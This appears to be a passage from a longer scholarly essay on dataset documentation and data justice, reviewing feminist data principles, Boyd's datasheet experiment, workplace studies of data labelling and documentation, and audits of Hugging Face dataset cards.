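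Many important things go uncounted. Klein and D'Ignazio mention the artist Mimi Ọnụọha's *Library of Missing Datasets*, which presents these gaps as hints about what a society considers important. One remedy they recommend is counterdata, which activists or communities collect because official bodies don't. Such data is useful, since officials can easily deny a problem that nobody has counted. The racial bias in the health algorithm came to light only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

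The Feminist Data Manifest-No puts much more emphasis on refusal. Ten scholars began it at a University of Michigan workshop in August 2019, and *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023) reprints it in full. Its 32 statements each pair a refusal with a commitment. It refuses to let anyone use data about people forever, and commits to laying data to rest when it no longer serves the people it describes. It also rejects online systems in which people can't say no, and "damage-centred" research, which collects evidence of a community's suffering and can reproduce the harm or profit from it.

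In an accompanying reflection, Jas Rault, one of the ten, defends the right of Indigenous communities to withhold knowledge from outsiders, even when this conflicts with open data. A community could still document the data it keeps private by publishing a datasheet for it.

The case for refusal is strongest where being counted is dangerous. D'Ignazio and Klein describe a "paradox of exposure," in which the people who would gain most from being counted may also be in the most danger from it. They write that after the United States Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion, personal data became an important legal weapon against people seeking one. A dataset that could improve abortion care could also help prosecute patients. A promise of confidentiality protects those patients only as long as everyone who holds the data honors it.

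Both sides accept part of the other's case. Klein and D'Ignazio want people to be able to reject a project outright, and the Manifest-No supports data that communities make for themselves. They differ about what to do when the people concerned aren't involved. The Manifest-No's eighth statement refuses work "about" minoritised people and commits to working with and for them. Read strictly, it would rule out a study based only on hospital records, such as the one that exposed the health algorithm. That seems too strict when an institution is already using the records to make decisions, because refusing the study would leave the patients subject to the algorithm without protecting their privacy from the hospital.

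Data justice is a broader idea that covers both concerns. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, defined it in 2017 as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. Fair visibility includes both representation and privacy, so neither data collection nor refusal is right by default. This makes the idea less useful as a rule, because someone still has to decide whether representation or privacy matters more in each case.

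Sometimes a project can avoid the conflict by collecting data about the more powerful party. Sutherland and colleagues describe *Pollution Reporter*, an app for people living near oil refineries in Ontario. It connects companies and their pollution to health harms, and collects no data about its users. A database of landlords' evictions could work similarly if it left out tenants' names. But exposing the health algorithm's bias required data about the patients, and in such cases the important question is who controls the data.

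### An audit of the book itself

Green's complaint about codes of ethics applies to most of the principles above. Principles as broad as "challenge power" are hard to check, because a company could claim to have examined power and nobody could disprove it.

D'Ignazio and Klein made it possible to check at least their own book by publishing targets for whom it would cite and feature. They asked Isabel Carter, a student research assistant, to audit every person, project and organisation it mentioned. The table gives the main targets and the results for the draft they posted online for review and for the final manuscript.

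| Target | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of cited feminist scholarship by people of colour | 36% | 32% |
| 75% of feminist data projects led by people of colour | 49% | 42% |
| 75% of all citations and examples from women and non-binary people | 67% | 62% |
| 30% of projects from the Global South | 8.5% | 7% |
| 50% of projects featuring and quoting people directly affected | 49% | 34% |
| 50% of projects from outside universities | 88% | 78% |
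| A transgender example or theorist in every chapter | 3 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| An Indigenous example or theorist in every chapter | 5 of 10 | 7 of 9 |

All six percentages fell during revision, and only the target for projects from outside universities was still met. Results were better for the targets for individual chapters, perhaps because a single addition can be enough for a chapter to meet its target. Another target was to include a non-visual way of presenting data in every chapter, but its final result is printed as "TK", an editor's mark for text still to come.

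The percentages fell even though the book gained many references of the kind D'Ignazio and Klein wanted. References to scholarship and projects led by people of colour rose from 92 to 243, but those led by white people rose from 136 to 475, so the first group's share of the two combined fell from about 40 to 34 per cent. D'Ignazio and Klein explain that they turned to the academic work they already knew when reviewers asked for more citations. They considered leaving the endnotes out of the count, which might have improved the results, but decided that this would misrepresent the book.

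The audit's results depended on how Carter defined and assigned its categories. Carter usually had to determine people's race and gender through online research, without asking them. Carter counted an organisation as white if its board or staff was all white, and classified General Motors as "white" and "man" because it appears in the book for discriminating against a Black woman, Emma DeGraffenreid. Carter acknowledges that some trans and non-binary people keep their identity private to avoid discrimination, so an audit meant to include them can misclassify them or draw unwanted attention to them.

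In Bovens's terms, this is a good example of the first step in accountability, because the authors gave an account that made them look worse and explained why. Readers can question and judge it, but missing a target carried no set consequence. The targets also measure only who appears in the book, not whether a data project that follows the seven principles gives anyone more power.

The result is also a small piece of evidence that stating one's position does not by itself change whom one cites. D'Ignazio and Klein describe themselves in the introduction as two straight, white women with four advanced degrees between them, and they discuss what this might prevent them from seeing. They still relied on the sources that academics like them usually cite. They learned how much only when they counted their citations after finishing the revisions, and they had not planned time for another pass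 to correct the balance.

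## Experiments on whether datasheets change what engineers notice

The argument that datasheets help their readers depends on whether an engineer who opens one will notice a problem they would otherwise have missed. Boyd tested this in an experiment in July 2020, as part of the doctoral project that also produced the guide for engineers, and published it as a journal article in 2021.

### Hidden cameras in a jewellery shop

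The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it. Boyd recruited them through a meetup group, online forums and referrals, and paid each of them $40 for an hour. They used their own computers and shared their screens.

Every participant read the same brief, in which a national chain of jewellery shops wants to hide cameras at eye level because thieves have learnt to look for the ones on the ceiling. The chain's first model will only detect faces, and will be used to collect pictures of customers. The chain will then try to recognise repeat offenders, and one day perhaps suspicious behaviour.

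Participants also received 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample of a much larger dataset. Boyd had selected them so that about 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. A model trained on such pictures would probably work less well for women and people of colour. Boyd planted three other problems in the brief. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this use, shoppers would be filmed without their knowledge, and the chain might act against people merely for looking suspicious.

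Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which Boyd had filled in with a mixture of real and invented details. It described two of the four problems: the dataset might not represent the population by skin colour, age or gender, and some people had probably posted pictures of others without permission. It didn't mention the shops. This omission is realistic because a dataset's makers rarely know what a later user is planning.

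Boyd did not tell participants that the study was about ethics. They had 25 minutes to decide "whether and how" to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked. In the interview afterwards, Boyd asked first about their plans and the model's limitations, and only then whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised one.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
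|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the eleven people with a datasheet read at least part of it. This surprised Boyd, who had planned to rebalance the groups if too few did. Three of the ten opened it, exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but came back when they had questions about the data. The eleventh person never read it and was the only participant who named no issue.

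Of the participants given a datasheet, 64 per cent raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33 per cent of those without one. Boyd reports no significance test. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.22, which means that if the datasheet made no difference, random assignment would still produce a split at least this uneven about 22 times in 100. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +59 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a very large benefit and also with none.

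Leaving out the person who didn't read the datasheet would make the first figure seven out of ten, but it could bias the comparison. Somebody who ignores a datasheet may pay less attention to everything else too. The other group presumably includes people like that, and there is no way to identify and exclude them.

What people had on their screens when they first raised an issue is more informative than the totals. Of the seven people with datasheets who raised one, four were reading the datasheet at the time. The other three were looking at the brief or the photographs, as were all four people who raised an issue in the group without datasheets. That is three of the eleven people with datasheets and four of the twelve without, which are similar rates, so the datasheet may have given people another chance to notice something without making them more alert in general. The four who were reading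 the datasheet might also have found a problem in the brief a few minutes later.

The datasheet prompted participants to raise an issue six times in total, three of them while reading about something technical. One participant read that the pictures were a random selection from the photo-sharing site Photobucket and began to wonder who used the site and whether software had picked out the faces. Bender and Friedman had predicted this when they proposed data statements, expecting that a plain description of the data would get people thinking about its likely effects even without a question about ethics.

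The gap was smaller for the problem the datasheet described most fully. According to Boyd's table of individual issues, five people with a datasheet and four without brought up biased training data while working. (The entries for this issue add up to more than the 15 people Boyd counts in the text, so the split is approximate.) The dissertation's abstract says that people with datasheets noticed issues "earlier and more frequently", but Boyd gives figures only for frequency. Noticing was often gradual, with someone calling face recognition "scary" long before making a definite objection, and Boyd decided not to report the time to first recognition.

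### What people did once they had noticed

The participant who spent longest on the ethical questions, at more than nine minutes, had a datasheet. At first it reassured them, because its existence suggested that somebody had already raised the concerns. But they kept reading and found a flaw in its promise that people could ask for their pictures to be removed. The datasheet's author had also disclosed that the dataset was on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps old versions of files, but had not connected the two facts. The participant pointed out that anyone with a link to an earlier version could still get a deleted picture.

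Another participant joked through most of the datasheet, saying "don't care" at the answer about confidentiality. Then they reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was "No", and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A shorter datasheet without the unanswered or embarrassing questions would not have prompted this reaction.

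People who read the same facts in a datasheet still held different values. One worried about how badly a false match could hurt an innocent shopper. Another thought that missing a thief would be worse and was willing to accept extra false alarms.

Participants made few decisions in the 25 minutes, so Boyd learned about their decisions mostly from the interviews. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that split, which looks stronger than the main result. I would not rely on it, because Boyd recorded many possible remedies and this one had the most lopsided split. One of the four also had a practical motive for replacing the dataset, which was to get pictures from the shops themselves. Those would match the security footage better, but collecting them would presumably mean photographing more customers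 with hidden cameras.

Some other remedies came up more often among participants without a datasheet. The only person who considered stopping the project had no datasheet, and neither did four of the six who wanted a human to check the system's output. Many participants were concerned about privacy or consent, but only two, in either group, considered doing anything about it.

Their remedies for the bias also varied in quality, so noticing a problem did not ensure that they handled it well. Two people thought of darkening pictures of light-skinned faces. One, who had no datasheet, began looking for a way to automate it. The other, who had a datasheet, dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ as well. The person who recognised the most issues, also without a datasheet, had warned that police data is biased but later suggested making the photographs match the criminal population.

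### Other explanations and missing pressures

Every person without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview. Boyd raises the possibility that they may have noticed it earlier but thought it irrelevant to the task, and argues that a datasheet still serves its purpose if it makes engineers treat such issues as relevant. That seems right, but if they had noticed earlier, the experiment measured what people thought worth mentioning rather than what they noticed.

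The experiment also suggests that asking engineers directly about issues could be a quicker alternative to datasheets. Five of the twelve named an issue only when Boyd asked, and a manager could ask the same question in ten seconds. Boyd suspects that engineers asked at every meeting would eventually say "no" out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't give the second group some other document of the same length, so we can't tell whether the datasheet's questions mattered or whether a one-line warning about skin colour would have worked as well.

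Boyd wrote the datasheet, ran the sessions and decided alone which remarks counted as recognising an issue. The screen recordings showed whether a participant had a datasheet, so this coding was not blind. A second person could have checked it using transcripts with references to the datasheet removed. Ambiguous remarks did not affect the main count, because every participant who made one went on to raise an issue clearly.

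The timing may also have affected the results. The sessions took place during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. Both groups were affected, so this can't by itself explain the difference between them. It may have reduced the difference by making people without a datasheet unusually alert, or increased it by making the datasheet's readers more receptive. Less topical faults might also be harder to spot. The participants were unrepresentative too. Three appeared to be women and none were Black, which could matter in a face-recognition task.

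Finally, no participant had a launch date, a month's work already put into the photographs, or an employer who wanted the cameras installed, so they could criticise the project without consequences for themselves. The datasheet was also one of three things they were given to look at, whereas in a company it might be a link that nobody follows. At work, however, they could have asked someone about the data. The participant who found the GitHub problem wanted to know how the makers had decided that each picture contained a face, the sort of question that begins the second step of accountability, but there was nobody to ask because AVID, the company named in the datasheet, was fictional.

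### Later tests are few

No direct replication of Boyd's experiment seems to exist. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications on dataset documentation, collected by early 2025. Of these, 51 propose a tool and only eight study one in practice. Boyd's experiment is among the eight, but several of the others are interview studies or counts of published documents. The reviewers found that proposals for tools meant to help readers scrutinise data gave no evidence that the tools made scrutiny easier, quicker or more effective. Proposals for tools meant to make dataset creators reflect generally lacked such evidence too.

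Designers involved stakeholders in only 10 of the 51 proposed tools, and used what they heard in two. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) drew on feedback from practitioners, who said that they usually come to a dataset with one use in mind and look for problems that affect that use. Pushkarna and colleagues drew lessons from deploying more than 20 Data Cards. Feedback and deployment experience can improve a design, but neither involves comparing people who have the document with people who don't.

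The closest recent experiment tested a different kind of document. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a longer report. Participants, who included developers, compliance experts and members of the public, finished their tasks faster with the card and did them better on average. Developers rated its usability at 67 out of 100, against 59 for the report, though some participants wanted the report's greater depth. The results suggest that the objections to the length of Boyd's datasheet were reasonable. But everyone in the comparison had a document, so the experiment didn't test whether having one helps, and an easier document can still leave out the awkward "No" that changed one reader's mind.

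*Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes a user study in which participants analysed two versions of Wikipedia's page views by country. One was protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals, and the other by rounding. Participants read each version's documentation before starting its tasks, and the researchers alternated the order of the versions so that practice would not favour either. Again, nobody worked without documentation, so the design can't isolate the documentation's effect, but the study's tasks are closer than Boyd's to what data users normally do.

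Documents may also make people too trusting. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI systems to ordinary users, included a simple dataset card showing how the training data was distributed. One participant said a higher curve would make them more confident that the developers had "a big pool of data to pull from". But the health algorithm also had a large dataset, and it still predicted the wrong thing. Boyd's most thorough participant kept looking after being reassured at first, but a busier reader might have stopped there.

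### What a decisive experiment would need

Repeating Boyd's study on a larger scale would be a reasonable start. If the true rates are 33 and 64 per cent, two groups of about 50 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Paying 100 participants at Boyd's rate would cost $4,000, although transcribing and coding their sessions would cost much more. If the true difference is half as large, each group would need about 175 people.

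A better design would add two groups, one that gets only the direct question about ethical issues and one that gets a short card. Each participant would examine several datasets, some sound and some with faults that have not been in the news. Including sound datasets would help distinguish a document that helps people find faults from one that makes them suspicious of everything. Some of the datasheets should be vague or evasive, as a cautious company's might be, to measure how often they falsely reassure people.

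The main outcome should be what participants do with the data. They could train a model or reject the dataset, and researchers could then measure the errors of any trained models for each group of people, using test data that participants never saw. The most convincing experiment would take place on real projects inside companies. It would randomly assign whole teams to work with or without a datasheet, so that people who have one don't share it with teammates who don't. It would record whether each team changed the data or delayed a release, and whether anyone more senior overruled the team.

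None of this would test the other argument for datasheets, that writing one improves the dataset, and none of Boyd's participants wrote one. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign teams, before they collect any data, to answer the datasheet's questions at the start, just before release or not at all. Auditors who don't know which group each dataset came from would then examine the finished datasets. If the teams that answered early produced no better data than the teams that answered late, that would count against Gebru and colleagues' main reason for wanting people to write datasheets by hand.

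## Interviews and workplace studies of how documentation gets written

No one has yet randomly assigned teams to write datasheets, so the best evidence about how people write them comes from asking people to do it and interviewing them afterwards. In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues did this with 14 people, mostly engineers or data scientists, on four teams at one large technology company (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). Each participant gave an interview, answered a datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and gave a second interview about two weeks after the first. Two of the researchers had co-written "Datasheets for Datasets", so they had no obvious reason to be biased against its questions.

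### Fourteen people and a long form

Heger and colleagues analysed 11 completed datasheets and found that most answers gave little detail. Only one datasheet was detailed throughout. Its writer spent five or six hours on it, mostly noting where the company already kept the information. Others took between half an hour and three hours. Many people answered the first part of a question but ignored the follow-up request for a description, which Gebru and colleagues had added to prevent bare yes-or-no answers.

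People who didn't know an answer usually left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person asked a colleague to confirm anything. Those who trained models often didn't know how the data had been collected, while engineers who worked closer to the collection struggled with the questions about cleaning and labelling. A datasheet that one employee fills in alone will probably have the same gaps.

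The researchers were most concerned that participants connected the questions with responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy and safety, only when an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. Even someone who had trained as their team's contact for responsible AI listed other benefits of documentation first. When asked whether there were tasks their dataset shouldn't be used for, five people gave some version of "no", and others mentioned only company policy or regulations. One data scientist objected to speculating about how a dataset might affect people and thought the document should just list approved uses. People at this company wanted to know whether they were allowed to use a dataset and seldom asked whether using it was a good idea.

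This is weak evidence against the argument that answering the questions makes dataset makers reflect. The participants received every question at once, in a 15-page Word document, without the guidance on when to answer each one. Their datasets already existed, and nobody was paying them for the extra work. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrives continuously, although Heger and colleagues had asked for static data, which the questions suit. One of them responded to the question about when the data was collected by pointing out that collection had started when the company was founded. A few participants did find the exercise thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets while filling in the form.

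For these reasons, Heger and colleagues warn against reading the study as an evaluation of datasheets. It may still show fairly accurately what happens when busy people get a long form to fill in after the data is finished, which is presumably how many companies would introduce datasheets.

### What a missing note can cost

The consequences of poor records may take years to appear. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, lending and poaching. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and were about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data leads to a series of worse problems later. Ninety-two per cent of the practitioners had experienced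 at least one cascade, and 45 per cent described two or more in a single project.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the world differ from the training data | 54.7% | Weather moves a roadside camera, and the model stops detecting traffic violations |
| Developers don't know the subject well enough | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching in the wrong places because most attacks are missing from its data |
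| Collectors and developers have different incentives | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations don't document data for each other | 20.8% | Collaborators change the structure of a medical robotics dataset, and the team loses four months of data |

Poor documentation was the least common of the four problems, reported by 11 people. The categories overlap, but even perfect datasheets would leave most of these problems in place. A written explanation of why the five-minute setting mattered might have saved the GPS data. Documentation would have helped less in the case of a community health worker in India who, according to a startup founder, earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality and had stopped trying.

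The missing facts were often mundane, such as the season or the type of equipment. One team matched readings from a power plant with satellite images, but had to guess what the plant's timestamps meant and guessed wrong. Teams tended to discover such faults by chance, while looking through individual records. Another team, collecting data in a Nordic sea, had written a plan beforehand and taken extensive field notes. When a problem turned up later, the team was able to save a large part of the dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break. Datasheets don't include a question about lunch breaks, and someone filling in a form months later would probably not have remembered the time.

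Sambasivan and colleagues blame the incentives in AI for much of this neglect. The title of their paper, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", is a remark by a practitioner working on healthcare in India. New models lead to publications and jobs, while careful work on data is hard to measure and easy to overlook. Clients want impressive demonstrations quickly. University courses mostly use tidy, ready-made datasets, so graduates may never have had to document one.

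The percentages are useful for comparing causes, but they are based on what people chose to recount. Nobody examined the failed projects independently or compared them with well-documented ones, so we can't know from this study how many failures better documentation would have prevented. Another interview study, with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, also found that documentation was among their biggest challenges. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) quotes that study's finding that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

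### Who settles what a label means

Both of the larger studies so far concentrated on people who build models. The sociologist Milagros Miceli and several colleagues observed the people who label the data, spending several weeks in 2019 at each of two companies that collect and label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed young people from the city's slums at the minimum wage. The other, in Sofia, paid refugees from the Middle East by the picture or annotation. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combines these observations with thirty interviews, including some with the computer vision companies that order such work.

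The client decides on the categories and writes the instructions. Managers at the labelling company pass them on, and workers sort images into those categories. A worker who is unsure about an image or disagrees with a category usually accepts the manager's judgement, and the client's interpretation overrides the manager's. High agreement among annotators may therefore show only that they followed the same orders.

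A datasheet is likely to miss this because the client, as the dataset's owner, would normally write it. The client sees the categories as part of the specification, and any argument about them may have gone no further than a manager in another country. The datasheet's questions don't help much either. One asks whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by race, and the client can truthfully answer yes without explaining who chose the racial categories or whether they make sense. Another asks who collected the data and what they were paid, but not whether they could object to an instruction.

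Miceli and colleagues compared six examples of dataset documentation, including both templates and applications of them. Only one covered the hierarchy in which people produced the data, only one covered how they resolved discrepancies, and only one gave the reasons for the label categories. As a remedy, they propose "reflexivity", a term they take from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in which everyone involved examines together how their positions and assumptions affect the data. This resembles Harding's advice that researchers should study their own community. Reflexivity would be difficult to practise by filling in a form, especially for a worker whose next assignment depends on the client.

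*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news coverage of gender-related violence in several languages. The annotators discussed the work over repeated rounds, and the organisers treated them as having relevant expertise. This arrangement reveals disagreements about categories while there is still time to change the categories.

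### When workers redesigned the forms

Miceli's team kept working with the two companies until late 2021. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports on two and a half years of research that included 33 interviews and five online workshops. The paper calls the Argentine company Alamo and the Bulgarian one Action Data.

At Alamo in 2019, documentation mostly meant counting each worker's errors, which the quality assurance department turned into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. The researchers criticised this in a report to the company. Alamo then put an analyst in charge of a new approach. The analyst asked staff what they needed and created a wiki for each project, covering its tools, procedures and lessons. Some clients liked the wikis so much that they began editing them and sharing them with their own staff. By the end of 2020, one team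 leader wondered "who am I doing this for?" after repeated requests for additions from the company's largest client, which ordered 90 per cent of its projects.

The workshops in October 2021 showed that Alamo's wikis had moved far from their purpose of educating workers, who made little use of the extensive documentation. Some workers had not realised that they could look at the wikis for other projects. Others couldn't open them, or found that the useful details were missing because clients wanted the information kept confidential.

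By then, Action Data had moved 90 per cent of its projects to workers in Syria recruited by a partner organisation. Its managers had designed three forms: one setting out the scope of a project, one describing the finished dataset, and one reviewing what had gone wrong. The managers completed them in English, which most of the workers couldn't read. The workers received only the task instructions, translated into Arabic.

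In one workshop exercise, three researchers from a Nordic university played the part of data labellers. The researchers had ordered labels for thermal video of a harbour, to train an alarm for people falling into the water. They came up with many sensible questions that a labeller might ask, about categories, difficult cases and how precise the annotations had to be. The real labellers then added questions the researchers had missed, about how much they would earn and about the ethics of the data, including possible harm to the people in it and the effect of violent images on labellers.

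The table gives the main things that workers at the two companies wanted a project's documentation to tell them.

| Workers' question | Why they wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Who is the client, and what has it ordered before? | To know what to expect |
| How many people are on the project, and what does each earn? | At Action Data, managers divided the client's payment equally among the team |
| How difficult is the task, and how exact must the work be? | Exact work takes longer, and rejected work can reduce pay |
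| Where does the data come from, and is any of it violent? | To check that it is legal and to prepare for it |
| What product will the client train with it? | To understand the purpose and, at Action Data, to ask for a written promise against harmful uses |
| How have the instructions changed, when, and who changed them? | Clients often revise a task after it has started |
| What went wrong last time? | To learn from it, and to tell the client if the price was too low |

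A datasheet gives a dataset's users information from its makers once the data exists. These workers wanted much of the same information before they started, and a way to send complaints back to the client. Clients and managers negotiated the required precision without the workers, whose hourly wage would halve if more exact outlines took twice as long to draw and the price per image stayed the same.

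The request for a promise about harmful uses also had some basis in experience. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, an essay about later work, Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were labelling satellite images for drones.

The managers of the two companies had designed quite different documents, but the workers wanted largely the same ones. The main exception was pay, which came first for workers at Action Data, who earned by the task. Alamo's workers had fixed salaries and regular performance reviews, so they were more interested in what each client expected. The study is good evidence that a document's contents depend on who helps to design it.

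There is much less evidence that the redesign changed anything. Action Data had already started a machine learning course for its workers after an earlier report from the researchers. After the workshops, the researchers helped its workers and managers start discussing pay. But Miceli and colleagues do not report that wages rose, that the workers' version of the forms was adopted, or that anyone measured whether the labels improved.

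Action Data's managers did use documentation for accountability in Bovens's sense. One explained that a written scope of work prevents clients from inventing new requirements later. It gives a small company something to point to when a client complains or demands more. Even so, workshop participants noted on their process diagram that when a job proved harder than expected, the client would pay more or send less video "if clients are kind". The Syrian workers had no equivalent document to use with Action Data.

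### Time, readers, timing and confidentiality

The most familiar obstacles to documentation are lack of time and lack of credit. One data scientist told Heger and colleagues, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The researchers also cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, but between a quarter and a third didn't label the columns. Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to count data work towards promotion and want conferences to require documentation. Participants at the technology company suggested rewarding teams that had documented their data with faster internal approval.

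One team there had started documenting its data without any reward. It had built a model on a dataset of unknown origin, regretted it, and now kept a text file recording where its data came from. That is encouraging, but the team documented only what had caused it trouble. One of its engineers judged the datasheet's other questions by whether they concerned the data's origin, and found many of little use. People who document data out of self-interest will probably leave out problems that affect only the people in the data.

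Writers also don't know who will read the documentation. Most participants in the datasheet exercise wrote for themselves or their own team and didn't explain terms that an outsider would need. They had some reason to doubt that anyone else was reading, since colleagues would glance at a wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask what was in it.

Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, suggest a way to make these documents useful to a definite reader, the software engineer. Engineers work from lists of requirements, so Peng and colleagues converted statements from ten model cards and ten datasheets, including the one for the polarity dataset, into requirements. They found plenty of usable material, along with repetition and uneven detail. They had deliberately looked for good examples and did the conversion themselves, so we don't know whether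 a working team would bother. It is also easier to write a requirement about a performance limit than about the fact that nobody asked the film reviewers for consent.

Timing is another problem, because people who document a dataset at the end have to reconstruct decisions they barely noticed making. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* proposes prompting data scientists to think about a model card's contents while they are still developing the model. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes a team that recorded its decisions as it went. While building World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from different cultures, the organisers discussed community feedback in a shared document. Nine of them wrote further reflections four months after collection ended, and the document meant they didn't have to rely on memory alone. The organisers were also studying themselves for a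 research paper, so they had a stronger motive to keep records than most employees have.

Many of the people Heger and colleagues interviewed would rather have software write the documentation, and several considered the code the best record. The researchers accept automation for simple facts and for attaching legal approvals, but warn against automating the questions that require judgement. They would instead have the form respond to what people write. If someone answers that a dataset identifies demographic groups, for instance, the form might prompt them to check whether a model works equally well for each group. The researchers based their seven recommendations on the interviews and the completed forms, but did not test the recommendations.

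In these studies, Alamo's wikis come closest to a trial of such advice. The company had a template, a specialist in charge and support from management. It still had problems with workload and access, which suggests that better forms alone won't be enough.

Legal caution may lead companies to produce more documentation, but also to focus it on approvals and keep it from people who could dispute it. Gebru and colleagues once warned that candid answers could expose a company to legal risk. But an engineer at the technology company hoped that datasheets would protect staff from "a disciplinary committee", and participants asked for more questions about liability. They saw a datasheet partly as proof that they had permission. At the labelling companies, confidentiality restricted who could read the documents. Action Data let only managers and the relevant clients see its database of all past projects.

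### Research without the employer's permission

All of these studies depend on who agrees to talk and what they are willing to say. Volunteers probably care more about documentation than their colleagues do, which makes the thin answers in the datasheet exercise more worrying. Having people fill in a form also revealed things that interviews alone would have missed, since participants could praise datasheets in general and still write "Yes" where a paragraph was needed.

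Employers also influence what researchers hear when a study needs their permission. Alamo's managers negotiated over how many workers could attend the workshops, and which ones. They repeatedly declined to invite a client and turned down a session for workers alone, citing scheduling. Action Data allowed such a session. The researchers had planned to discuss documentation there, but the workers mostly wanted to talk about earning enough to support their families. Alamo's workers were also paid too little to escape poverty, so they might have complained more in a private session than they did with managers present.

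Miceli later started the Data Workers' Inquiry so that data workers could do the research themselves. According to Miceli, funders were sceptical, and the first person to offer help was Timnit Gebru, who by then directed DAIR, an independent research institute. Recruitment relied on relationships from the earlier fieldwork and went slowly at first, partly because there was no previous project to show people.

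Information about data work can also come through a union. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports on a seven-month project, from August 2024 to March 2025, between the data workers' union ACMU and the organisation PersonalData.IO. The two agreed on how to divide the funding. Participants gathered what they knew about the companies in the industry, and a data scientist combined it into a map. They also jointly wrote the consent form for a questionnaire, which the union sent out through its own network. The map shows the chain of companies behind data work, which a client's datasheet does not have to describe.

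This approach has its own selection problem, because people who join a union or volunteer to investigate their employer probably have more grievances than the average worker. Workers whom managers choose for a workshop probably have fewer, or are more careful about mentioning them. Researchers could estimate both effects by recruiting people each way from the same company and asking them the same questions.

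## Counts of what published documentation contains

Anyone can download published documentation and count what it contains, while studying how people write it requires an employer's cooperation. Most audits of this kind look at Hugging Face, where each dataset's page displays its card. They cover far more datasets than the interview studies and don't depend on volunteers, but their results depend heavily on what the researchers count as an answer.

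*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.5 per cent of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a dataset card with any text in it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found card files for 58.2 per cent of the 24,065 datasets there in March 2023, but almost half of those files were empty, so 30.9 per cent of the datasets had a card with any text.

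The newest count is from September 2026, when Hugging Face had 1,028,533 datasets. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found card files for 71.1 per cent of them but didn't check whether the files contained anything useful, so this figure is comparable with the earlier 58.2 per cent, not the 30.9 per cent. If the same proportion of files were empty as in 2023, about 38 per cent of datasets would have a card with text.

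### Which questions go unanswered

Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. Yang and colleagues used software to search 7,433 cards for these headings, and counted a card as complete if each heading had any text under it, even one vague sentence. By this measure, 86.0 per cent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets were complete, compared with 7.9 per cent of the cards for datasets nobody had downloaded.

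Lang Oreamuno and colleagues used a stricter rule. Two of them read a random sample of 321 cards and judged whether the text matched its heading. In 68 per cent of cards there was at least some description of the dataset, and in 67 per cent there was some content on its structure. But only 17 per cent had anything on how the dataset was created, and 9 per cent on considerations for use. Yang and colleagues, who used software to check all the cards in their study, found these last two sections in 15 and 8 per cent. The two methods gave similar results, so the low figures are probably not due to either coding rule.

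Some of these numbers have since been misreported. Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that about 2 per cent of cards contain the considerations section, but their table gives 8 per cent. The smaller figure seems to be the section's share of the words in the 100 most popular cards, which was 2.1 per cent. Arda and colleagues repeat the 2 per cent figure as a completion rate.

More recent figures show no improvement. Kapitsaki (2026) audited 11,682 datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, only 3.47 per cent of the cards described their source data and 6.81 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. These figures are lower than the 2022 figures, but differences in the coding rules could explain the gap.

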